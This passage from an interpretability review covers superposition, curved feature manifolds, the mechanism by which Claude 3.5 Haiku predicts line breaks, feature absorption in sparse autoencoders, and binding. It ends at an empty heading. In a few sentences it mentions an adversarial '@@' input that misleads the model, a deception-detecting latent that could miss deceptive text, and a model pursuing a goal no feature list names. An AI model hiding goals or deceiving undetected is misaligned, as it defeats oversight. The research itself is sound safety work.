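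Even with enough latents, an autoencoder may fail to recover correlated features. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 autoencoders on artificial features that systematically occurred together. None recovered the full dictionary, and none merged features as theory predicts for the best possible solution. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with about ten times as many active latents as there were active features. The best match between a learned direction and a true one typically had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, far below the required 0.95. Correlated sparse features can thus yield a dense code, which is one reason to be cautious when interpreting dense latents in language models.

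*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger artificial benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features. On it, as in language models, better reconstruction does not reliably mean better latents. Prieto and colleagues suggest using their word data for similar tests. Whoever designs such a test has to decide in advance whether the right answer for a merged pair is one direction or two.

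### Errors in unusual company

Constructive interference saves space by using context as evidence of which features are present, so it fails when the context is misleading. In the two-feature example, if the first feature appears without the second, the activation is 0.71 and the readout is 0.5 for both. That is too low for the first feature and too high for the second, and no decoder can determine from this activation which one was present.

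A ReLU and a negative bias change the error but do not remove it. Prieto and colleagues found that suppressing the readout for "Christmas" in December passages that lack the word also lowers it when the word appears somewhere unexpected. The effect is worse for "mbar", which the autoencoder cannot reconstruct at all outside its usual context. An average over ordinary text hides these failures because unusual combinations are rare.

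Language models may have a similar problem. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the angles between the activations for separate concepts and used them to predict which combinations a model would get wrong. They tested small networks trained on artificial commands such as "jump twice", and language models that answered questions combining two facts or recalled facts in different languages. In all three settings, models combined concepts more reliably when the concepts' representations were nearly orthogonal.

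This is indirect evidence that overlap causes errors. Lu and colleagues did not change the overlap and observe the effect, and closely related concepts may be hard to combine for other reasons. They also had to subtract the average activation of each broad group of inputs first, because differences in topic and prompt type otherwise dominated the angles. The overlap that predicts errors is therefore what remains after removing much of the shared context.

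### From a one-layer autoencoder to a language model

The autoencoder's design favours the result, partly because it stores and reads each feature along the same direction, so two features with similar directions must also have similar readouts. A language model can use different directions for writing and reading. Suppose it stores two features along (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which are almost parallel. Reading them with (0.5, 5) and (0.5, −5) recovers both exactly, although these long reading vectors would amplify any noise about fivefold. Garg and colleagues prove that such arrangements are possible in general, but not when the storing and reading vectors must all have lengths close to 1. Similar directions in a language model are therefore not enough to show that it has merged two features.

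The autoencoder's task also matters, because it has to reproduce every word in a passage and a language model does not. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters in a small transformer, but they had trained it to list the words that had appeared so far, which is close to the autoencoder's task. Repeating the main experiment on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, gave similar results, so the clusters are not specific to Wikipedia.

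The theory is also incomplete. Prieto and colleagues do not fully explain when constructive interference or filtering dominates. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same tied ReLU decoder can identify which on/off features are active if the features are independent and up to about m/log d of them are active on average. Its guarantees for arbitrary combinations, which would cover correlated features, allow only about √m active at once.

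The best evidence that correlations shape larger models comes from Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They start from word embeddings, vectors that simple models learn from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Such models approximately recover the leading components of a table whose entries are log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ), where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j appear together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. From the regularities in this table, Karkada and colleagues predicted how words for months and years would be arranged, and the predictions matched both word embeddings and the internal representations of large language models. (Whether the resulting circles and curves are more than arrangements of ordinary directions is a separate dispute, in which Prieto and colleagues distinguish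 them from "value-coding" features that carry a number such as a coordinate.)

The arrangement of the months survived in word embeddings even after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months. The use of many other words varies with the time of year, and their co-occurrence with each month was enough to preserve the arrangement. The relevant correlations can therefore involve a large part of the vocabulary, so a study of a few features in isolation could miss them. But a match in where the directions lie does not show that a language model's later layers use the overlap to recover one feature from another, as the autoencoder does with "Beatles".

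## The view that features are continuous and curved

So far a feature has mostly been something that an input may or may not have, such as a mention of Christmas. Variables with no "off" state, such as a token's position, fit this description badly. Dates, sizes and degrees of belief are similar once a text brings them up. On the view that features are continuous and curved, a network represents such a quantity along a curve in activation space, and the value determines where on the curve the activation lies. Researchers call the curve a feature manifold. (A quantity that varies in two ways, such as a location on a map, has a surface instead.)

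The activation probability p gives little information about such a feature, because tokens differ in where they fall on the curve. Researchers have reported curves for numbers, colours, dates and places. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) reports them even for a model's running estimate of the average of a series of numbers.

### Features that need several dimensions

A curve that bends cannot lie along a single direction, so this view needs a definition of a feature with several dimensions. Filling a plane is not enough, since any two ordinary features with different directions do that. Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to every input on which the feature is active. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

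- The parts are statistically independent. The latitude and longitude of place names might be an example, if knowing one gives no information about the other.
- The parts exclude each other, so that they are never active together. A code with a separate direction for each breed of dog is like this.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts where one varies while the other stays at zero. When a feature does split in either way, the ordinary superposition account already works with separate directions, and grouping them would add nothing. Points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 form an irreducible feature. When the horizontal coordinate is 1, the vertical one must be 0, and when the horizontal coordinate is 0, the vertical one must be 1 or −1. The coordinates therefore depend on each other, and rotating the axes does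 not change this. The circle also has no straight stretch along which one part could vary while the other stayed at zero.

Real activations satisfy these conditions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues turned them into scores. One score measures the least information the two coordinates share under any rotation. The other measures the largest proportion of points that lie close to a straight line. Among 1,000 groups of sparse autoencoder latents from GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two. The scores therefore identify the known examples fairly well, but they don't provide a sharp cutoff. They also depend on the data. For example, latitude and longitude are not strictly independent for places in the United States, because those places do not fill a rectangle, so a researcher has to decide how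 much dependence makes them one feature.

Engels and colleagues use this definition to revise the superposition hypothesis, dropping only the assumption that each feature has one dimension. In their version, an activation is still a sum of many sparse features, but each irreducible feature has its own small subspace, and the subspaces are nearly orthogonal. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, uses a similar sum and considers curved representations compatible with both linearity and superposition.

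### Curved, unreadable and magnitude-coded features

People use "non-linear" for several situations with different consequences. Suppose a network represents the date as a point that moves around a circle once a year. Like the circle of weekdays, this circle is curved but still linear, because it lies in a plane and its contribution adds to those of other features. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense, and say that in calling the features non-linear they meant only that they are not one-dimensional.

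A linear readout can recover the value from some curved representations but not others. On the circle, it cannot recover the day number from 1 to 365, because any weighted sum of the coordinates returns to its starting value at the end of the year and takes most values twice along the way. It can still tell summer from winter. On an open curve, a linear readout may recover the value. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that a linear readout explained 98.5% of the variance in the number of characters so far in a line of text, although the model represented this count along a curve that twisted through six dimensions. A successful linear readout is therefore not evidence that a representation is straight.

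A network can also store information in the length of a vector instead of its direction. The clearest example is historical and comes from a different kind of network. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and keep their memory in a single vector. They trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The smallest networks used one direction per symbol and marked a token's place in the sequence by scale. With made-up scales, the memory of the sequence b, d, a would be

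b + 0.1d + 0.01a.

The strongest component is b, so the network outputs b first. It then receives b as its next input and removes it from memory, which leaves d as the strongest component. Csordás and colleagues called these "onion" representations because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

To test this explanation, they edited the memory so that the network would repeat a different sequence. The table shows how often the edited network produced exactly the intended sequence.

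| What the edit assumes | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate subspace for each position | 0% | 18% | 100% |
| A separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| One direction per symbol, scaled by position | 87% | 91% | 94% |

At width 64, only the onion edit worked, and neither a linear probe nor an MLP probe could decode the whole sequence at once. The onion edit also worked on larger networks, which had ordinary linear subspaces, so we cannot tell from its success alone which code a network uses.

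The memory in this example is still a sum of fixed vectors, one for each combination of symbol and position. But "b in first place" and "b in second place" point in roughly the same direction and differ mainly in length, so no linear readout can separate them. Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility, and this memory has only the first. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that an onion suits only sequences that the network recalls in order or in reverse, and they did not test transformers.

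### Why the curve ripples

A curve uses more dimensions than seem necessary to represent a single number. Storing 150 values as vectors of length at most 1 shows the benefit most clearly. The six-dimensional loop in the table goes around once in one plane, twice in another plane and three times in a third plane.

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Distance between neighbouring values |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0.013 |
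| Circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Rippled loop | 6 | 0.090 |
| A separate orthogonal direction for each value | 150 | 1.41 |

If the numbers lie along a straight line, a little noise is enough to confuse 41 with 42. A longer line would help, but transformers rescale activations before each layer's computation, which removes much of the difference in length between vectors. Giving each number a separate direction avoids the confusion but requires 150 dimensions. It also places 41 as far from 42 as from 142, so a small error in the estimate looks the same as a large one.

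The rippled loop is a compromise that works much like the hands of a clock. The hour hand alone shows the approximate time, but neighbouring minutes are hard to tell apart. The minute hand makes them easy to tell apart but repeats every hour, so reading the exact time takes both hands.

Gurnee and colleagues derive the ripples from a simple goal. They start with 150 vectors in 150 dimensions, each similar to its near neighbours and orthogonal to the rest, and they join the ends of the range into a circle so that every value has neighbours on both sides. They then look for the best copy of this arrangement in a few dimensions. Under squared error, the best copy keeps the top principal components. Every value has the same pattern of similarities around it, so these components are waves around the circle, and the slowest waves come first. Five components consist of a constant, a sine and cosine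 that go around once, and a sine and cosine that go around twice. If only very close neighbours were similar in the original arrangement, the five have nearly equal weight, and the similarity between two values an angle Δ apart is

(1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5.

The similarity in five dimensions is 1 when the values coincide and falls to 0 at 72 degrees. It then falls to −0.25 at about 104 degrees and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle, although the original similarity was 0 at all these distances. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing", after a similar effect in signal processing. In superposition terms, it is the interference caused by squeezing 150 directions into five dimensions.

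The derivation shows that ripples are the best way to reach this particular goal. It is an assumption that training gives a network such a goal, but the measured representations look as if it does. In the model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the average activations for different character counts show the same rise and fall in similarity. Sine and cosine waves explain at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible.

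Curvature also lets later layers compute more functions of the same value. If a value such as the year is represented along a straight line, a weighted sum of the coordinates can only rise or fall steadily with the year, so it cannot peak in the 1970s. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) point out in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* that weighted sums can produce more complicated functions if the curve has extra coordinates that vary as the square or cube of the value.

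Modell's later study tested this on Llama 2-7b, using the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The method searched for the functions of the release date that a linear readout could predict best, rather than predicting the date itself. Combinations of the top five functions roughly separated the decades. For 17,381 places in the United States, combinations of the top 32 functions picked out many individual states. Modell could also change the release year the model gave for a work by moving the work's activation along the time curve.

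If curvature provides resolution, a network that no longer needs precise values should be able to flatten the representation. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern like this in DINOv2, a vision model that divides each image into patches. In the early layers, each patch's position occupied many dimensions, and a linear readout could recover it almost perfectly. By the final layers, the representation of position had collapsed to a nearly flat two-dimensional sheet, and the exact position was no longer recoverable.

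### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides to break a line

Gurnee and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of a model computing with such curves. They examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum line width. The model receives only a sequence of tokens with no indication of their lengths, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains and how wide the earlier lines were, and then whether the next word fits. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, the model placed line breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

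In the main example, the line width is 50 characters, and the current line ends in "also called" after 42. If the next word is "tin", the line grows to 46 characters and the word fits. If it is "aluminum", the line would need 51 characters, so the model predicts a line break instead.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations after the first few layers for each character count from 1 to 150. These averages formed the rippled curve, and six principal components captured 95% of the variation between them. A sparse dictionary with 10 million latents contained ten that covered the same curve. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. Several attention heads in the first layer, the units that move information between tokens, produce the curve together. Each head's output lies along a nearly straight line, but the sum of their outputs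 bends. Five of these heads together explain 93% of the variance in the count, and eleven heads across the first two layers explain 97%.

**The comparison with the line width.** The token for each earlier line break carries a similar curve for the width of the line it ended. An attention head compares a vector from the current token with vectors from earlier tokens, and takes most of its information from the tokens with the largest inner products. Before the head transforms them, a count and an equal width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Certain heads rotate one curve against the other, so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. In the simplest case, with both quantities on circles, the inner product becomes

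cos(width angle − count angle − offset),

which is largest when the line is nearly full. The same rotation works for every line width. If the two quantities were single numbers, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing without a peak where they nearly match.

One such head cannot measure the remaining space by itself. The first head that Gurnee and colleagues describe gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other heads use different offsets, and their combined output is a two-dimensional curve that distinguishes all the relevant values.

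Near the end of the model, where it determines whether to break the line, the number of remaining characters and the length of the likely next word lie in almost orthogonal subspaces, with only moderate curvature. If these two quantities are the axes of a graph, a straight line separates the cases where the word fits in the remaining characters from those where it does not. On real text, a three-dimensional version of this boundary gave a position with a line break a higher score than a position without one 91% of the time. Some errors occur because the model does not always predict the next word correctly.

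Interventions show that the model uses these representations. Deleting the subspace for the character count substantially worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when the replacement affected only the six dimensions.

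Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to find an input that causes the model to make an error. Some of the counting heads respond to "@@" in files that record changes to code, where it marks a new starting point. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" passage drew the heads' attention away from the earlier line break, and the model no longer predicted a new one. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only moderate effects, and many of those with strong effects were also associated with code. This supports the explanation better than a good fit to ordinary text would, because the heads' behaviour in one setting helped to predict an error in another.

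The character count is also a dense variable. Ten latents cover it and about two are active at a time, so each is active on about a fifth of the tokens in this kind of text. Gurnee and colleagues note that the subspace as a whole is used so often that other features are less likely to share it.

Even so, they do not conclude that discrete features are the wrong description. The ten latents reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks, and dictionaries of different sizes found very similar latents. Gurnee and colleagues regard the two descriptions as equivalent views of the same object. They prefer the curve here because it replaces many interactions between latents with a single rotation, and they call the extra pieces in the discrete description a "complexity tax". But they found the curve by way of the latents. Their earlier attempts with probes had failed because they did not know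 which quantities to look for. (Which description better matches the model's computation is the subject of separate experiments on circles and tiling.)

### Two general theories

Modell and colleagues propose a theory of which properties a representation's shape should share with the quantity it represents. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between any two. An on/off feature has a single value that is either present or absent, while the dates of the year form a circle. Their first hypothesis is that each value has its own direction, which changes continuously as the value changes. If so, an interval of values is represented as an unbroken curve and a circle of values as a closed loop, however much the curve or loop bends.

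Their second hypothesis concerns distances. For values close together, the cosine similarity between their directions should depend only on the squared distance d² between the values, through some function g that decreases from 1. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so for a small d it is

2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) d².

A small step d in the value therefore always moves the activation by the same multiple of d. Adding up these steps makes length along the curve proportional to the distance between values. The straight-line distance across a bend need not be proportional to the distance between values, so the theory allows ripples.

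The theory fitted dates well. In a text-embedding model from OpenAI, distances along the loop had a correlation of 0.97 with distances around the calendar. Colours fitted a circle of hues less well. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century were in almost perfect order along the curve, but they were not evenly spaced. Modell and colleagues then replaced the year with log(2019 − year), since GPT-2 appeared in 2019, and the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 takes up 4.6 times as much of the curve as the decade from 1900 to 1910.

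Modell and colleagues chose this scale after the first one had failed, though it seems plausible that a model would represent recent years in more detail. Any smooth curve would pass the length test for some choice of distance, since distance can always be defined as length along the curve. The theory's prediction can fail only when the distance is fixed in advance, as it was for dates. Modell and colleagues also note that a suitable distance would be difficult to find by hand for features such as emotions.

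Fel and colleagues propose regions instead of curves. On their *Minkowski Representation Hypothesis*, a network has groups of reference points, or archetypes. Each active group contributes a weighted average of its archetypes, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Three archetypes, for example, can produce any point in the triangle between them. The activation is the sum of the contributions from a few groups. For an image patch that shows a rabbit, one group might contribute a mixture of animals, another a position in the image, and a third a depth. (The Minkowski sum of several regions is the set of all points obtained by adding one point from each.)

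The argument for this hypothesis comes from how attention works. Each head outputs a weighted average of vectors from the tokens it attends to, and the layer sums these outputs. Fel and colleagues prove that this sum has the form the hypothesis requires. However, the hypothesis also requires a fixed set of archetypes, and the vectors that a head averages change with the image. The proof also leaves out what the MLPs add.

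Fel and colleagues describe their evidence from DINOv2 as preliminary. Using only about ten archetypes per image, they reconstructed the patches as accurately as a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 latents. This comparison favours the archetypes, because they are chosen for a single image, while the autoencoder's dictionary has to cover every image. They also found that a straight path between two patch activations soon moves away from the real data, while a path through neighbouring activations stays close to it. They take this as support for their hypothesis, but a sum of convex regions is itself convex, so straight paths should stay inside it. The finding fits the hypothesis only if different patches use different groups, or if real activations leave much of the region empty.

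If the hypothesis is correct, steering a model towards a concept should have an end point, the archetype, and steering past it should make the activation less meaningful. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why strong steering often stops working. The hypothesis also implies that we cannot tell from one layer's activations which regions produced them. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles but also of three line segments, so the same activations could come from two features with three archetypes each or from three features with two each. Fel and colleagues therefore recommend using attention weights and earlier layers as additional evidence.

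The two theories differ on what lies between represented values. The midpoint between two distant points on a curve usually represents no value, while the midpoint between two archetypes is an ordinary mixture of the two.

### How common such curves are

The main objection to this view is that a few well-chosen examples do not show how much of a model consists of curves. A program can compute the character count of any text, so Gurnee and colleagues could average activations for each count and test the result. They acknowledge that the approach becomes difficult for concepts without a known scale. Modell's probe likewise needs a label for every example. Researchers have mostly looked for curves where they already expected a continuous quantity, so their success rate is weak evidence about the rest of the model.

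The search by Engels and colleagues is less open to this criticism because they started from groups of latents without specifying a quantity. They found few interpretable examples, and could not tell whether they had failed to interpret some candidates, their clustering was too weak, most such features have more than two dimensions, or few such features exist.

However, Gurnee and colleagues also found the same rippled shape in the model's representations of row and column numbers in tables. Counting curves could also understate their importance, because a quantity such as position affects every token, while most sparse features affect very few.

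As with dense features, even a large number of curves would leave room for superposition. A hundred curves with six dimensions each would take up only 600 of 4,000 dimensions. Filling the space would take several hundred curves, all in constant use. Gurnee and colleagues call for methods that detect geometric structure without a researcher naming the quantity first. Without a reliable method like this, nobody can say whether a large language model contains dozens of such curves or thousands.

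## The view that representations are composed rather than drawn from a list

A list of features can grow long because its entries are neighbouring values of one quantity, in which case a curve can replace them. It can also grow long because its entries are combinations of separate properties, such as "red circle" and "blue square". On the view that representations are composed, a network stores the separate properties and builds each combination from them as required. The properties can still be linear directions, so the dispute is over which directions the network itself uses and which ones an analyst's dictionary has added.

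### A thousand objects from thirty parts

Olah compares several ways of encoding coloured shapes with on/off neurons, and the differences are easier to see in a larger example. Suppose objects appear one at a time, and each has a colour, a shape and a size. Each property has ten equally common values and varies independently of the others, so there are 1,000 possible objects.

| Code | Neurons | Active at once | Inputs on which each neuron is active |
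|---|---|---|---|
| List: one neuron per combination | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Components: one neuron per value | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Overlapping components: two of five neurons per value | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Dense: an arbitrary pattern per combination | 10 | about 5 | about 50% |

Replacing the list with components reduces the number of neurons from 1,000 to 30, but each neuron is active a hundred times as often, and three are active at once. Real text has many more than three attributes, including language, tense, topic and tone. With 200 attributes of ten values each, a complete list would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, and a representation built from components would have 200 of them active on every input.

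Components also let a network handle combinations that never appeared in training. Suppose a later layer computes a score by adding contributions from the colour, shape and size. The scores of 28 well-chosen objects then determine the scores of all 1,000. There are 30 contributions, but two are redundant, because adding a constant to every colour's contribution and subtracting it from every shape's or every size's leaves the scores unchanged. With the list, each object has its own weight, and training does not set the weights of objects that never appeared in it.

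The list's advantages are that it can represent a red circle and a blue square together, and that a later neuron can select any set of objects from it, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles. A weighted sum of components cannot make that selection. The wanted pair and the unwanted pair each contain black, white, circle and triangle once, so their total scores are equal and no threshold separates the wanted objects from the unwanted ones.

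Olah notes that a linear probe for "red" would also succeed if representations were drawn from a list, since it can add up all the neurons for red objects. A successful probe is therefore not evidence that the network has a separate component for red.

Olah describes composition and superposition as competing for the same space. For example, ten on/off neurons have 1,024 possible patterns. Ten features that combine freely would use all of them, while 1,000 objects that appear one at a time need only one pattern each. With this dense code, however, a weighted sum of the neurons' activations can no longer pick out most colours or shapes.

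A code can combine superposition with composition when composition is limited. Thirty on/off features have about a billion combinations, but only 1,000 occur here, because an object has one colour, one shape and one size. This restriction lets the 15-neuron code use only five neurons for each attribute. Five neurons have ten pairs, so each colour can turn on a different pair, and ReLU(a + b − 1) recovers a colour exactly from its two neurons a and b. The colours are in superposition with one another, while colour, shape and size compose. The recovery would fail if an object could have two colours, because their neurons could include the pair for a third.

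A neuron can also respond to several things because of what it computes. One way to compute the product of two quantities uses the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4.

A layer that approximates this product can have some neurons that respond to x + y and others that respond to x − y. Every neuron then responds to both x and y, even though the layer has enough dimensions to represent them separately. At the extreme, theorists have constructed networks that memorise data by extracting individual binary digits from their weights or inputs, with no features in any ordinary sense. Those networks need extremely precise numbers, so training is unlikely to produce them.

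### Why a sparsity penalty favours the list

The sparsity penalty favours merging features that always occur together, and with enough latents it also favours merging independent ones. Suppose the network represents the 30 components along orthogonal directions, each with value 1 when present. A sparse autoencoder with 30 latents can find them, and each object adds 3 to the sparsity penalty. An autoencoder with 1,000 latents can give each object its own latent, pointing along the sum of its three directions. The reconstruction is equally good, and the penalty per object falls to √3 (about 1.73). Variants that limit the number of active latents also favour merging, because one active latent replaces three.

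Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give an example with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary finds the six individual colours and shapes, while a larger one lists the nine colour-shape pairs. A larger dictionary can therefore give a sparser description that is further from what the network does.

### How a specific latent absorbs a general one

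Something similar happens when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies a word that starts with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call the general feature the parent and the specific one the child. They prove that the sparsity penalty pushes an autoencoder not to represent the parent separately whenever the child is present.

Let the parent and child have orthogonal directions w₁ and w₂ of length 1, both with value 1 when active. The construction has a setting δ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no absorption:

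- The first latent reads along w₁ − δw₂ and writes w₁.
- The second latent reads along w₂ and writes w₂ + δw₁.

When only the parent is present, the activation is w₁. The latents have the values 1 and 0, and they rebuild w₁ exactly. When both are present, the latents have the values 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂,

which is also exact. The value of δ makes no difference to the reconstruction, but the average penalty is

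P(both) × (2 − δ) + P(parent only),

which falls as δ rises. If the parent is active on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, full absorption reduces the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. Most autoencoders keep the written directions at length 1, which makes the saving smaller but does not remove it.

Autoencoders trained on artificial data with four independent features recovered all four. When one feature (the child) implied another (the parent), the parent's latent switched off whenever the child was present. The effect was weaker when the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, but the parent's latent still fell from 1 to 0.67 when both were active.

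Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using the first letter of a word as the test property because the correct answer is known. In a dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 appeared to detect words starting with S. It was active on most of them but not on "short", where latent 1085 was active instead. The direction of latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity. But latent 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 normally was, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

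Ablation showed that the model relied on this contribution. On "short", removing latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than removing any other latent. After the part of latent 1085 along the probe's direction was deleted, removing the rest had no significant effect.

They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds trained by others, and found more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only when the main latents do not activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates. All these tests concern spelling, so they do not show how often absorption affects other kinds of features.

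Absorption makes dense features look sparser than they are. If many common words starting with S have their own latents, the "starts with S" latent is active less often than the model represents that property. Researchers can easily miss the words on which it stays inactive, because they usually describe a latent from the text that activates it most strongly. A latent that seemed to detect deception could similarly fail to activate on some deceptive text.

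### Taking latents apart

If large dictionaries list combinations, their latents should be divisible into smaller parts. Leask and colleagues tested this by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 latent directions of a dictionary for GPT-2 small. They trained it to rebuild each direction from a few of 2,304 "meta-latents".

About four meta-latents per direction explained 55% of the variance. A latent for Albert Einstein was built from parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. A latent for rugby combined sports, Ireland and words starting with R, among other parts. A language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a much smaller dictionary trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

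The results suggest that many latents in large dictionaries are partly combinations of those in small ones. But 45% of the variance remains unexplained, and some of it may be specific to Einstein. Prieto and colleagues found that features that often occur together have similar directions, so "Einstein" could lie close to "scientist" even if the network stored it as a single item. The decomposition alone therefore can't show whether the network builds "Einstein" from parts such as "scientist".

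Larger dictionaries also capture information that smaller ones lack. Leask and colleagues added latents one at a time from a dictionary of 1,536 latents to one of 768. Latents unlike any in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, while close matches tended to make it worse by counting the same information twice. One of the new latents, which responded to "make sure", had no counterpart in the smaller dictionary. A growing dictionary therefore adds both missing features and redundant combinations, and its size alone does not show how many of each it contains.

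### Structure that no list would name

Some interpretability researchers doubt that any list of features, however long, could fully describe a network. They accept that networks represent many properties as directions, but dispute that every important part of the computation is a direction with a simple meaning of its own.

One reason for this view is that a list can be complete without explaining anything. In a short story by Jorge Luis Borges, a man with a perfect memory gives every number its own name and does not understand that this is the opposite of a number system. A dictionary with one latent for every training example would have the same fault, because it would reconstruct the data perfectly without showing any of the rules that connect one example to another.

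A variable can also be essential to a computation without corresponding to anything in the input or output. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but someone who looked only at the text that made the counter high or low would struggle to interpret it, because its meaning comes from its role in the program. A direction could have different roles in different circuits, so that no single label fits it.

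The most far-reaching argument uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, and tacitly if it only behaves appropriately. A chess program may choose one move over another because a deep search gave it a higher average value. The program contains a variable for the chosen move, but perhaps none for the reason the move is better. Similarly, a network could use many small circuits to follow the rule for how a knight moves, without having a "knight rule" feature. On this account, circuits are more basic than features, which are sometimes by-products of them.

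These arguments are about what is possible, and they do not measure how much of a language model is tacit. Work on features can still be useful, since finding an explicit representation of something important is valuable even if others are missing. The arguments are strongest against a plan to list all of a model's features and conclude that the model is safe, because the model could pursue a goal that is not on the list.

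### Binding parts to the right objects

Composition has a problem that a list avoids. If a vector represents a green square and a blue circle by adding their components, the result is

green + square + blue + circle,

which is also the vector for a blue square and a green circle. The sum records which properties are present but not which belong together. Keeping track of that is called the binding problem.

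Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define the missing information exactly. They describe a scene by two lists of ones and zeros, a feature code F for which properties are present and an object code O for which combinations are present. The binding information in a representation Z, beyond what the features explain, is

I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z),

where I measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. In the example, if both pairings are equally likely, knowing all four features leaves exactly one bit to find.

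They then trained probes on vision transformers, which keep one vector for each patch of an image and often another that summarises the whole image. In scenes with several objects, the summary vector held less than half of the binding information. Most of what it held was quadratic, so a probe had to multiply pairs of the vector's entries to read it. The patch vectors together held almost all of the binding information. Separate vectors make binding easier because properties of the same object can share a vector, but binding is still difficult when one vector has to describe several objects.

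Multiplication is also the classical solution. In a tensor product, which *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026) reviews, a table M stores each pair as the product of two vectors:

M = (green)(square)ᵀ + (blue)(circle)ᵀ.

If the shape vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, multiplying M by the vector for "square" returns exactly the vector for "green". The drawback is that M grows quickly. With ten colours and ten shapes it has 100 entries, and each further attribute with ten values multiplies that number by ten. If each value has its own coordinate, each entry stands for one combination, so M is still a list of combinations, except that a rule now assigns every new combination its place.

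Language models seem to use a less demanding method to link entities with their attributes. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that models attach matching vectors, called binding IDs, to an entity and its attribute. Given a green square and a blue circle, "green" and "square" share one ID, and "blue" and "circle" share another. Every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families did this. The IDs vary continuously, and models distinguish two IDs more easily when the IDs are further apart.

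Later work found that IDs based on order are only part of the mechanism. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave nine models lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie. A model could find the answer by the position of the clause, by looking for the clause that contains "pie", or by following a pointer to "Ann" that it had retrieved earlier. To tell these mechanisms apart, they moved activations between prompts designed so that each mechanism would give a different answer. In lists of twenty clauses, position determined the answer near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of one model's behaviour in the middle. A combination of all three mechanisms predicted the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement.

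An ID such as "second clause" would fit poorly in a list of features because it is unrelated to the clause's content, and the same vector goes with "Ann" in one prompt and "Pete" in another. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, warn that a search for directions with recognisable meanings could overlook such vectors, because they encode information by reference. A model needs them for almost any text with several entities, so they may also be dense, and some latents that are active on many tokens may serve as IDs.

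### When a combination is a real feature

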